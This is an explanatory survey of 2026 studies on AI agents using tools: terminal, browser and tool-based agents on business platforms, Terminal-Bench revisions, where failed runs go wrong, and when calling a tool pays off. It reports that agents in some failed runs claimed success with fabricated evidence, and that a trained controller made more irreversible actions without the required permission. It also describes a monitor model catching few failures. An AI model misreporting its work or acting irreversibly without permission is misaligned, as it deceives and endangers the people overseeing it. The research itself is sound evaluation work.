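*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested this argument at ServiceNow, a company whose software handles support requests and other office work. The tests used 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow's own, GitLab for software development, and ERPNext for orders, stock and accounts. One agent had ready-made tools from MCP servers, 83 for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext. Another operated each platform's website through a browser. The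 terminal agent had only a shell and a place to keep files. It worked mostly by sending requests to the platform's API, the interface that other programs use.

One task was to order an iPad Pro. The agent with ready-made tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket instead. The browser agent got lost in a page built from nested frames. The terminal agent's first attempts used badly quoted JSON and wrong addresses, but they failed cleanly. It then wrote the request to a temporary file, tried other addresses and placed the order.

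| Model | Ready-made tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

The figures are the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. Three of the four models solved about the same share of tasks with the terminal as with the browser, but the terminal cost less than half as much. Having both tools raised Opus 4.6's score only to 81.4% and did not raise Sonnet 4.6's.

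Agents did far worse with the ready-made tools, partly because the tools did not support 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. On the 444 tasks of types that every agent could attempt, Sonnet 4.6 solved 51.6% with these tools and 72.7% with the terminal. Many tools also accepted only a few of the fields that the platform's API accepts.

Bechard and colleagues then gave an agent a single tool that could send any request to the platform's API, with no shell and no files. Sonnet 4.6 solved 73.5% of the tasks this way at $0.15 each, and Opus 4.6 solved 79.2% at $0.25. The terminal's advantage over the ready-made tools therefore came almost entirely from flexible access to the API. Most of the tasks needed only a few requests, and 97.3% of Sonnet's calls on ServiceNow ran `curl`, a program for sending web requests. A shell should matter more when a task involves installing software or running long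 scripts. Letting Sonnet keep notes in files from one task to the next cut its cost per ServiceNow task from $0.78 to $0.44, but the single tool was still cheaper at $0.17.

With Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent also failed every task that required acting as another ServiceNow user, a switch the browser agent made in two clicks. The terminal agent sent a request to what looked like the right address and received code 200, which means success, but nothing changed because the feature depended on cookies in the browser.

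On programming tasks, an agent with only a shell can do worse than one with more tools. Bin and colleagues ran mini-swe-agent, which has only a shell, and SWE-agent, which has more tools, with the same two DeepSeek V4 models. On 80 tasks from the Claw-SWE-Bench Lite benchmark, SWE-agent solved about 77% and mini-swe-agent about 58%. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, the gap was about three percentage points and could be due to chance. The two agents also differ in their prompts and in how they manage long conversations, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

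### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is a widely used test of how well agents use a terminal. According to Snorkel AI, a company that supports the project, Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the first release in May 2025. It had 80 tasks, such as configuring a network or analysing data. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own container, a human-verified solution, and tests that check the agent's work. To pass, an agent must leave the container in the right state, but it can use any method to do so.

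Version 2.0 followed in November 2025 with 89 tasks. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of them (*Benchmarks as Software*). They note that a benchmark's instructions can prescribe too much, its tests can check too little, and the outside software it uses can change after release. Correcting the defects for version 2.1 raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents. The ranking hardly changed (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.958), whereas corrections to BIRD had reshuffled its leaderboard.

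By then the tasks were becoming too easy to separate the best models. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 91.4% on version 2.1, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Version 3.0 had 74 harder tasks, and the top model at its release, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 34.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%, compared with 83.8% on version 2.1, according to Terminal-Bench.

Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, corrected 19 and gave agents eight hours for every task. The new limits are based on a method from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). That paper reports that computing resources alone can shift a score by more than the gap between leading models. A tight limit on time or memory can make a run fail even though the model was on course to solve the task.

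The highest scores on version 4.0 in late November 2026 were 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so first and third place are about two tasks apart. Some of the rise from 34% on version 3.0 may be due to the longer time limit and the corrections. The current version, 4.1, has the same tasks with updated tests.

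### Locating the error that decided a run

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied when failed runs went wrong, which a score doesn't show. They used 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. The seven models, all from 2025, were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four with open weights: DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B. Each ran in three harnesses: mini-swe-agent, OpenHands and Terminus 2 (the benchmark's own agent). Most of the runs came from an earlier public collection.

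The researchers began with 240 tasks and kept the 89 that had runs from all 21 combinations of model and harness. These may not be the same 89 tasks as in version 2.0. The researchers also left out runs that crashed or timed out, so the results don't cover those failures.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, with supporting evidence. Two people then read every failed run separately and settled the final labels. Their agreement was high, although seeing the same draft may have made them more likely to agree.

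They marked three points in each failed run:

| Point in the run | Definition | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that, in hindsight, led to the failure | 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the agent never got back on course | about 12 |
| First visible sign | The first output to reveal that something was wrong | about 16 |

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came in roughly the first quarter of the run. The first visible sign of the error appeared about nine steps later, and some runs never showed one.

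Agents had a median of one step to recover between the decisive error and lock-in. This is shorter than the five steps between the median error step and the median lock-in step because Zhao and colleagues measured the interval within each run before taking the median. In 39.1% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the error, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after it.

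### A failed change of directory

In one of the failed runs, GPT-5 in Terminus 2 had to build a website inside a Git repository. It started in the folder `/app`, and at step 2 it tried to find the repository and move into it:

```
REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"
```

Here `find` looks for a folder called `.git`, `dirname` gives the path of its parent folder, and `cd` moves there. The command printed nothing, which is normal for a successful `cd`, so the model treated the repository as the current folder, but the shell was still in `/app`.

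Zhao and colleagues don't explain why the move failed. Perhaps `find` found no `.git` folder. In that case, `dirname` would turn the empty path into `.`, and `cd .` would stay in the current folder and return an exit code of zero. A checker like StateMirror would probably have let the command through, because the shell computed the path only when it ran the command.

At step 6 the model tried to create a Git branch, again with no output, and then wrote every page of the site in `/app`. The first visible error came at step 23, when the model ran `git add -A` to prepare the finished site for saving and got `fatal: not a git repository`. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, at step 3 would have exposed the mistake before the model wrote any pages.

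The published run shows no error at step 6, which is odd because Git normally prints the same error when someone tries to create a branch outside a repository. Terminus 2 reads a terminal screen, so it may have captured the screen too early, or the published version of the run may be abridged. If the message did appear, the failure was visible 17 steps earlier than labeled.

Zhao and colleagues placed lock-in at step 6, but the agent could still have looked for the repository and copied the pages into it at step 10 or 20. They call a run unrecoverable when they saw no later recovery, even if recovery was still possible. The median of one step is therefore more a measure of how quickly agents stopped questioning a mistake than of how quickly the damage became permanent.

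### Causes of the decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues gave each decisive error one cause:

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| **Misuse of available information** | **57.9%** |
| Acting on an unchecked assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
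| Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| **Lack of knowledge or skill** | **32.8%** |
| Not knowing the subject, tool or API | 24.0% |
| Choosing a reasonable plan but carrying it out badly | 8.8% |
| **Obstacles in the environment, and other causes** | **9.4%** |

Gemini 2.5 Pro acted on a false premise when it had to create a shared folder, `/srv/shared`, using mini-swe-agent. It began with `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and received the error `sudo: not found`. This meant only that the program wasn't installed, but the model began to assume that it lacked permission. It then ran:

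```
mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research
```

The shell runs the part after `&&` only if the part before it succeeds. The second `sudo: not found` therefore meant that `mkdir` had worked and the folder existed. The model took the error as another sign that it lacked permission and eventually built the shared folder under `/root`, the administrator's home folder. The model could write there, so it probably had administrator rights all along. At the end, it checked the permissions on the wrong folder, and they looked right.

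A different annotator might call this a lack of knowledge about the shell, so the two main groups aren't clearly separate. Still, misuse of information was the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%.

The harness greatly affected whether a model succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of its runs in mini-swe-agent, 30% in OpenHands and 40% in Terminus 2. Zhao and colleagues compared complete harnesses, so they can't attribute these differences to any one feature.

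### How runs recovered

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Recoveries took a median of five steps. Bechard and colleagues similarly found that on ServiceNow, Sonnet 4.6's calls failed about as often in the tasks it solved as in those it didn't.

The agent's response to error signals mattered more. Zhao and colleagues found such signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but the agent reacted to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in. Timing may explain part of this gap, because the decisive error in failed runs often became visible only after lock-in, too late for a reaction to count.

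After lock-in, few agents stopped promptly:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

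Agents that repaired the wrong problem had detected a failure but misidentified its cause. Failed recoveries took a median of 12 steps, so Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent spends on repairs. A cap of five steps would be too strict, because about half of successful recoveries took at least that long. Making the agent test its diagnosis before each new repair may work better. In the shared-folder run, `ls -ld /srv/shared` would have shown that the folder already existed.

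In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point claimed a result or a finished task and gave false evidence for it. This fabrication was the main behaviour in 15% of failed runs. In 84% of cases it began at or after lock-in, so it usually covered up a failure that had already happened. A harness can guard against this by running its own tests before accepting the agent's final message.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch failures as they happened. They cut off 600 runs, half of them failures, at various points and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge from the opening part whether each run was already past lock-in. It was right about 82% of the runs it flagged, but it flagged only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements.

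Giving the monitor the requirements helped most when an agent had ignored one of them, raising the catch rate from 3% to 22%. But even with the requirements, the monitor flagged fewer than one failure in ten before lock-in. An automatic monitor like this could save some wasted steps but would seldom prevent the failure.

### How often the command itself was malformed

An agent can write a command that the shell can't run, which is a different problem from running the wrong command. Bin and colleagues measured this problem by running mini-swe-agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, on 995 tasks from four benchmarks. These included 241 Terminal-Bench tasks, which the researchers label version 2.1, although that version has only 89.

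Their rules searched the standard error of failed commands for signs of bad syntax, missing programs, wrong paths, refused permissions and invalid arguments. On every benchmark, fewer than one in 2,000 commands matched, which rounds to 0.0%. The agent still scored only 52.6% on the Terminal-Bench tasks and between 23.8% and 59.1% across the four benchmarks.

Other measures give a better idea of what went wrong. Between 6.8% and 13.7% of setup commands, such as those for installing software or starting services, ended with an error code. On three of the benchmarks, the agent made a detectable check of its work near the end of only 24% to 37% of tasks. In one Terminal-Bench task, it repeatedly tried to build and install a Python package, and over a third of its setup commands failed. Python couldn't import the package, but the agent stopped without testing this.

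The near absence of malformed commands is compatible with Shan and colleagues' finding that 7.9% of calls had unmet preconditions in older runs by much weaker models. Many of those errors involved SWE-agent's editor, which mini-swe-agent doesn't have. A well-formed command such as `python check.py` can also fail because a package is missing.

Bin and colleagues also detected errors differently, by matching patterns in standard error instead of having people check each case. These patterns would find nothing if a harness merged standard error into the ordinary output, as Anthropic's shell tool does. They probably missed some errors, because a rate of 0.0% seems very low for a category that includes wrong paths, when agents often have to guess where files are on an unfamiliar machine. They would also have missed the `cd` in the website run, which was well formed and printed no error.

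## Measuring whether a tool call is worth making

A well-formed tool call can run without errors and still waste time or leave the model with a worse answer than it would have given alone. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having models answer each question three times, once without the tool, once when forced to use it, and once when free to choose.

### Need, utility and a limited budget

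A model needs help with a question if its unaided score falls below a threshold for an acceptable answer. The utility of a call is the score with the tool minus the score without it. Utility can be negative, and it can't exceed the room left for improvement, so a call can't help a model that already has a perfect score. Affordability concerns which calls to make when there isn't enough money for all of them. With a budget of K calls, the best choice is to call the tool on the questions with the largest positive utility, up to K of them.

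Take five invented questions, scored from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.9:

| Question | Score without search | Score with search | Needs help? | Utility | Does the model search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | No | −0.4 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes | +0.7 | No |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes | +0.2 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes | +0.5 | Yes |

The model averages 0.46 if it never searches, 0.66 if it always does, and 0.52 when it chooses for itself. Searching only on questions 2, 4 and 5 would give 0.74. If it is limited to two searches, the best choice is questions 2 and 5, for an average of 0.70. Wu and colleagues keep a model's first K calls and ignore the rest, which here means searching on questions 1 and 3 for an average of 0.38, worse than never searching. A model can also need help that the tool can't give, as on question 3, which might be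 about someone who has never appeared on the web.

An agent can decide whether to call a tool by weighing the information it would gain against the resources the call would use. *ToolGate* (2026), which applies this idea to agents that work with images, traces it to a 1966 paper by Howard. A call continues to use resources after it returns, because the agent rereads the result on every later turn. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and reports that 68% of the calls could have been deleted or merged with others.

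### Results with web search and a calculator

Wu and colleagues tested six open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. The models had web search for three tasks: describing 500 people, places and other things mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations, answering 500 questions from such conversations, and answering 314 short factual questions. They had a calculator for the other three: 1,319 word problems with large numbers, 1,000 chains of multiplications, and 1,000 squares of numbers with up to 40 digits.

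Short factual answers and calculations were scored as right or wrong. GPT-4o split longer answers into separate claims and checked each one on the web, and the score was the share of correct claims. Three people reviewed the checks on 100 answers and mostly agreed with them, but Wu and colleagues consider this only limited evidence that the scoring is reliable.

The table gives the results for two of the models. The figures in brackets are the share of questions on which each model called the tool. "Hindsight" is the score from choosing the better of the unaided and forced answers to each question.

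| Task and model | No tool | Always | Own choice | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Descriptions, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Users' questions, GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 (40%) |
| Users' questions, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 (38%) | 0.66 (36%) |
| Short facts, GPT-5.5 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
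| Short facts, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 (100%) | 0.79 (41%) |
| Word problems, GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) | 0.76 (4%) |
| Word problems, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 (31%) | 0.70 (4%) |

On the descriptions, GPT-5.5 searched about as often as the hindsight policy would have, but gained nothing from searching. GPT-OSS-120B chose much better. It scored 0.72, compared with an average of about 0.66 if it had searched on a random 30% of the questions, and achieved nearly three quarters of the gain from always searching. On users' questions, it scored higher when it chose whether to search than when it never searched or always did. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models are unreliable judges of when to call a tool. That is fair when the models are compared with the hindsight policy, but GPT-OSS-120B's choices were clearly better than chance on these two tasks.

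Changing the search engine made little difference. With Perplexity, Brave or Tavily instead of Google, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.72 or 0.73 on the descriptions when it decided for itself whether to search.

### Calls that made answers worse

To see where search helped GPT-OSS-120B, Wu and colleagues sorted its descriptions by score into three bands: low (up to 0.1), middle, and high (0.9 or more). They counted a description as needing help if its unaided score was in the low or middle band.

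| Unaided answer | Moved up a band with search | Same band | Moved down a band or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed help (350) | 154 (44%) | 188 (54%) | 8 (2%) |
| Already good (150) | – | 102 (68%) | 48 (32%) |

Part of this pattern would appear even if search had no effect. An answer in the top band can't move up, so random variation in the scores can only move it down. Asking each question twice without search would show how much of the 32% is due to this variation.

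Some of the harm from searching was real, though. When GPT-OSS-120B described "Sky Blue" from memory, it wrote about the colour and every claim was correct. With search, it found results about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and a women's football club in New Jersey. It wrote about the two clubs instead, and only 58% of its claims were correct. The search had replaced an easy subject with a harder one that the user probably didn't have in mind.

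GPT-5.5 scored eight points lower on the short factual questions when it had to search. Because each answer was either right or wrong, the scores imply that searching corrected about 11% of the answers and made about 19% wrong. Wu and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, which they say may understate the value of tools to models that can reason for longer.

The utility of a tool call depends on the model as well as the tool. A calculator returns the right result for any calculation it receives, but a model that uses it badly can still get more answers wrong. With the calculator, Llama 3.2 3B corrected 10 of its answers to the word problems but got 219 wrong that it had solved alone. Llama squared none of the 1,000 large numbers correctly with or without the calculator, while GPT-OSS-120B went from 11% to 100% with it.

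### Why no agent can reach the hindsight score

Wu and colleagues describe the hindsight score as an upper bound, not a deployable policy. Achieving it requires seeing the answers with and without the tool, and knowing how good each one is, before deciding whether to make the call.

Luck also raises the hindsight score. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of being right on each attempt, with or without search. It would average 0.80 in both conditions, but picking the better of two independent attempts would score 0.96, because both fail only 4% of the time. GPT-5.5 ran at a temperature of 1, at which its answers vary from run to run, so some of its gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is probably luck that better judgement could not reproduce.

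Luck also affects the measurement of need, since a model may do unusually well or badly on a single run without a tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, ran each question ten times without a tool and counted the tool as needed if the model failed even once. By this definition, four small models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

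This definition is strict, since a model with a 95% chance of answering correctly on each run would get all ten runs right only 60% of the time. The definition also doesn't establish that the tool would have helped, so these percentages don't translate directly into lost accuracy.

The budget comparison is even more demanding because the model receives the questions one at a time, while the hindsight policy can compare all 500. The model has to decide whether to pay for a search on question 10 before it sees question 400, where the money might be better spent.

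Even so, models made basic mistakes with their budgets. Wu and colleagues gave them $10,000 for the whole set of descriptions and varied the price of a search. Most searched less as the price rose but still overspent, even when the prompt included the number of searches left. No model tested without that number in the prompt kept its spending under control.

A harness can enforce a budget by refusing further calls, and it can also stop a search that keeps returning useless results. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search source set up to fail. The agents judged 97% to 100% of its results useless. Most of them still rarely stopped querying it, and they followed a stopping rule in the prompt only partly, if at all. When the harness made them answer after five useless results in a row, every model's success rate on those questions rose.

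### Predicting need and utility

Wu and colleagues wanted a better guide to when to call a tool than the model's own choice, so they trained small neural networks on the hidden states of the six open models, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One network predicted whether the model needed help with a question, and another predicted whether calling the tool would improve the answer.

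For most models, the first network predicted need more accurately than the model's own report did, with the largest gains for smaller models. Changing the question from "Do you know the answer?" to "Do you need help?" could also noticeably change how often a model reported needing a tool.

Utility was harder to predict. The table gives the range across the six models on the search tasks. Each value is the chance that the network scores a random question with the property higher than a random question without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

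| Task | Need | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 0.55–0.80 | 0.56–0.69 |
| Users' questions | 0.54–0.67 | 0.53–0.67 |
| Short facts | 0.50–0.88 | 0.62–0.82 |

Predictions of need were reliably better than guessing in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task, while predictions of utility were in 10. Adding a description of the tool raised the utility figure only to 12. Need depends on what the model knows, which its hidden states partly reveal. Utility also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it, both of which happen after the prediction.

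Other researchers have found signs in hidden states that a model needs a tool. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a probe on a GPT-OSS model correctly classified 75% of 1,993 steps as requiring a tool or not. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar probe to reduce unnecessary calls.

Calling a tool whenever the model seems to need it works well only if the tool usually helps. On the descriptions, letting the need network decide raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76, which matched the score from always searching, with 28% fewer searches. But on users' questions, where search lowered this model's average, the same method reduced its score from 0.57 to 0.50. With the calculator, the method reduced Mistral Small 3.1's score on word problems from 0.51 to 0.43.

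Under a limited budget, using the network to choose when to call often beat the model's own choices, but the network had an advantage in the test. Wu and colleagues used it to rank every question before making any calls, while the model used up its budget on the first questions for which it chose to call. When the budget covered 40% of the descriptions, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.67 by its own choice and 0.71 with the network. A fairer test would use the network to decide on each question as it arrived.

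### Looking before acting in a shell or database

An agent that has to fix a file or update a database can't do it from memory, so whether to use a tool at all is rarely in doubt. The harder decision is whether to act now or look first. Suppose the agent in the shop example has to delete the cancelled orders from March. It could count them before deleting them:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
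WHERE month = '2026-03' AND status = 'cancelled';

DELETE FROM orders
WHERE month = '2026-03' AND status = 'cancelled';
```

A look like this is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake, times the chance that the look reveals it, times the work the mistake would cause, is greater than the work of looking. Suppose the condition is wrong one time in 50, the count always reveals the mistake, and restoring the data would take 500 steps. The look then saves 10 steps on average and takes one. But it changes nothing in 49 cases out of 50, so a measure that scores each call in hindsight would class nearly all of these looks as wasted.

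Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested this choice on a small scale in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. Their agent, Qwen3-8B, had to read a data file without knowing its format, and could either test one feature of the format at a time or run its code immediately. It always ran at least one test first, whatever the relative penalties for testing and for running code. When the prompt included estimated probabilities for each format, the agent adapted to the penalties, but its average reward rose only from 0.229 to 0.240, so always testing first lost little reward in this task.

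Whether a model checks before acting can also depend on details unrelated to the task. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, gave a DeepSeek model a list of which keys worked and asked it to open a door. The model could inspect a key first, but this only repeated information on the list. It inspected a key in 14 of 48 sessions, but in none of 48 when the conversation began with a remark that penguins are birds. In another version, it inspected first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool came first in the menu and in 1 of 12 when it came second. Skipping the check did no harm, since the door opened every time in both experiments. But a developer who wants an agent to check before deleting data should probably have the harness require it.

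Checking after acting can be valuable too. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They identified the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state in a fresh container and ran the benchmark's tests on it. Work after that point raised the success rate by 25.4 percentage points on average. That work includes repairs as well as checks, since finding an error is useful only if the agent can fix it.

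The agents checked their work in 99.5% of these runs. Bin and colleagues found a check near the end of far fewer runs, but they used a different harness and simpler rules for detecting one. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the checks caught 61% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of those. When a check found an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. A passed check is weaker evidence that the work is finished, because only 52% of the solutions that passed were right.

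### Comparing actions that change something

Forcing an unnecessary search does little harm beyond wasting money and perhaps worsening the answer. But forcing an agent to run `DELETE` may destroy the data needed to test the other condition, so each condition needs its own copy of the environment.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, tested whether tool calls were worth making in ToolSandbox, a benchmark whose tools change a simulated environment. At 1,036 points in runs by two Qwen3 models, they copied the environment, forced a different kind of next step in each copy, and then let the agent continue freely. They scored each outcome on task success, minus penalties for the interaction involved and for any critical error, meaning an irreversible action without the required permission.

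They then tested simple rules that always chose the same kind of step, and compared each with whichever rule did best on the same set of tasks:

| Rule | Average loss compared with the best rule |
|---|---|
| Always look something up | 0.007 |
| Always make a reversible change | 0.039 |
| Always ask the user | 0.165 |
| Always make an irreversible change | 0.210 |

Looking something up was usually the best of these rules, though the exact results depend on how heavily Liu and colleagues penalised questions to the user and critical errors. Individual comparisons were also noisy. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times at 725 of the points, the best step changed at 345 of them. A single run of each option is therefore a poor guide to what the agent should have done at a given point, even if the averages are informative.

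A developer can copy a container or a test database, but not a customer's inbox or a bank that has already paid out money. Even in a safe copy, a forced call isn't quite the call the model would have chosen. Some of the newest Claude models also reject forced calls.

Liu and colleagues used their data to train a controller that chooses what kind of step an agent takes. With Qwen3-4B, it raised the average score on unfamiliar tasks by 0.058 on ToolSandbox's own scale, which leaves out their penalty for critical errors. But critical errors became more frequent in every test of the final controller for which they give figures. The increase might be acceptable for an agent working on disposable test data, but probably not for one that can delete a company's records.

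## Why models call tools they do not need

Language models often call tools for questions they could answer correctly without them. One explanation is that a model's internal state indicates whether it needs the tool, but the model doesn't use this information. Another is that models underestimate what they can answer without tools. Training may also encourage the habit, because it often rewards a correct final answer without penalizing tool calls.

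### When2Tool

In May 2026 Sun and colleagues released When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 simulated environments, each with its own tools. The tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible without a tool, and the environments test three kinds of judgement:

| Judgement | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Can I compute this? | 20 + 20 | (39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703) − 702,386,298 |
| Do I know this? | The capital of France | The "coolant class" of Taskforce Nimbus-73, which is invented |
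| Can I trace this reliably? | The output of `print(2+3)` | The output of a program that starts at 27, halves even numbers, triples odd ones and adds 1, and counts the steps to 1 |

The six models were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Without tools, they solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

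With tools and no advice on when to use them, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Qwen3-1.7B made 864. Some of these calls were necessary, because Qwen3-1.7B could solve only 37% of the easy tasks without tools, and one environment requires two calls for every lookup. The evidence of overuse is clearer for Llama 3.3 70B, which could solve about 75% of the easy tasks without tools.

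### Prompts that discourage calls

Sun and colleagues told the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly. Qwen3-4B's tool calls on 2,250 tasks fell from 2,118 to 484, but its accuracy also fell by 18.5 percentage points, from 89.2%.

The prompt that reduced Qwen3-4B's tool calls also suppressed many that the model needed. On medium tasks, the model made 0.86 fewer calls per task and its accuracy fell by 20.7 points, a loss of 24.1 points per call avoided. The loss per call was 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. If each task had needed only one call, about one in six of the avoided calls on easy tasks, and about two in five on hard tasks, would have made the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

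It didn't hurt every model. Llama 3.3 70B made 22% fewer calls with the same prompt, and its accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

Asking models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting had mixed results. Qwen3-14B, when also told to use tools only if necessary, made 26% fewer calls and lost 1.3 points of accuracy. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. It wrote that it was going to use a tool but produced only about two valid calls in 2,250 tasks, so the drop is weak evidence of how well it judged whether it needed one.

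### Reading need from a model's activations

Like Wu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues looked for information about need in the models' hidden states, or activations. They used a linear probe, a simpler classifier than Wu and colleagues' neural networks, and built a separate one for each model in three steps:

1. The model answers 900 training tasks without tools. Each task it solves gets the label 0 (tool not needed), and each task it fails gets the label 1 (tool needed).
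2. The researchers run each prompt through the model once and record the activations at the last token, before the model writes anything. They join the numbers from all layers into one long list, *x*. For Qwen3-4B, the list has 94,720 numbers.
3. They fit a logistic regression, which finds a weight for each number and a constant *b* so that the formula below gives values near 1 for failed tasks and near 0 for solved ones. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting, since there are far more weights than tasks.

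```
p = 1 / (1 + e^-(w·x + b))
```

On 2,250 new tasks, the probes had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. This measure, also used for Wu and colleagues' networks, is here the chance that a random failed task scores higher than a random solved one, and it doesn't depend on a cut-off. With a fixed cut-off, the probes classified 85% to 89% of tasks correctly.

Sun and colleagues conclude from probes of models' internal states that models already encode whether they need a tool. But this need is fairly easy to detect in the benchmark, because hard tasks often contain enormous numbers or invented names. The probes' AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96 within each difficulty level, but each level mixes 15 environments, so a probe could score well partly by recognising the type of task. On Qwen3-4B at one setting, a probe trained only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones worked nearly as well as the original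 probe, with 82.2% accuracy and 0.469 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.456.

The When2Tool probe's results were weaker on ordinary questions. Without retraining, its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.80 on six sets of factual questions, closer to what Wu and colleagues found with their own networks. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) also points out that the probe's labels record whether a tool was needed, not whether the model overused it. The probe can predict that a model would succeed without a tool, but it can't explain why the model calls one anyway.

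### Steering the model with an opening sentence

Sun and colleagues used the probe to influence whether the model calls a tool. If the probe's score is below a threshold, the harness starts the model's answer with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the answer with a statement that the model needs a tool. The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. The probe adds less than a millisecond per task.

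With the threshold at 0.5, the models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. The best prompt with similar accuracy reduced calls by only 4.2%. With Qwen3-14B, steering and reasoning both reached 92.4% accuracy, but steering used 1,227 calls and reasoning used 1,634.

The models' results varied widely around the average. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2. The larger Llama's accuracy stayed between 88.4% and 89.2% at every threshold tested, and its number of calls barely changed, so its gain probably came from having an opening sentence at all rather than from the probe's choice of sentence.

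The method also reduced Qwen3-4B's web searches by up to 56%. The largest reduction was on 250 questions that each require combining several facts, where searches fell from 670 to 297 and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. But without a probe, a prompt saying that tool use was mandatory cut searches almost as much, to 312, with 36.0% accuracy. The prompt may have led the model to search once and then answer.

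Training the model directly on the same labels didn't work as well. Qwen3-4B became slightly more accurate after fine-tuning on the 900 tasks, but it made about as many calls as before. With 6,000 tasks, it made slightly more calls.

### Whether models underestimate what they know

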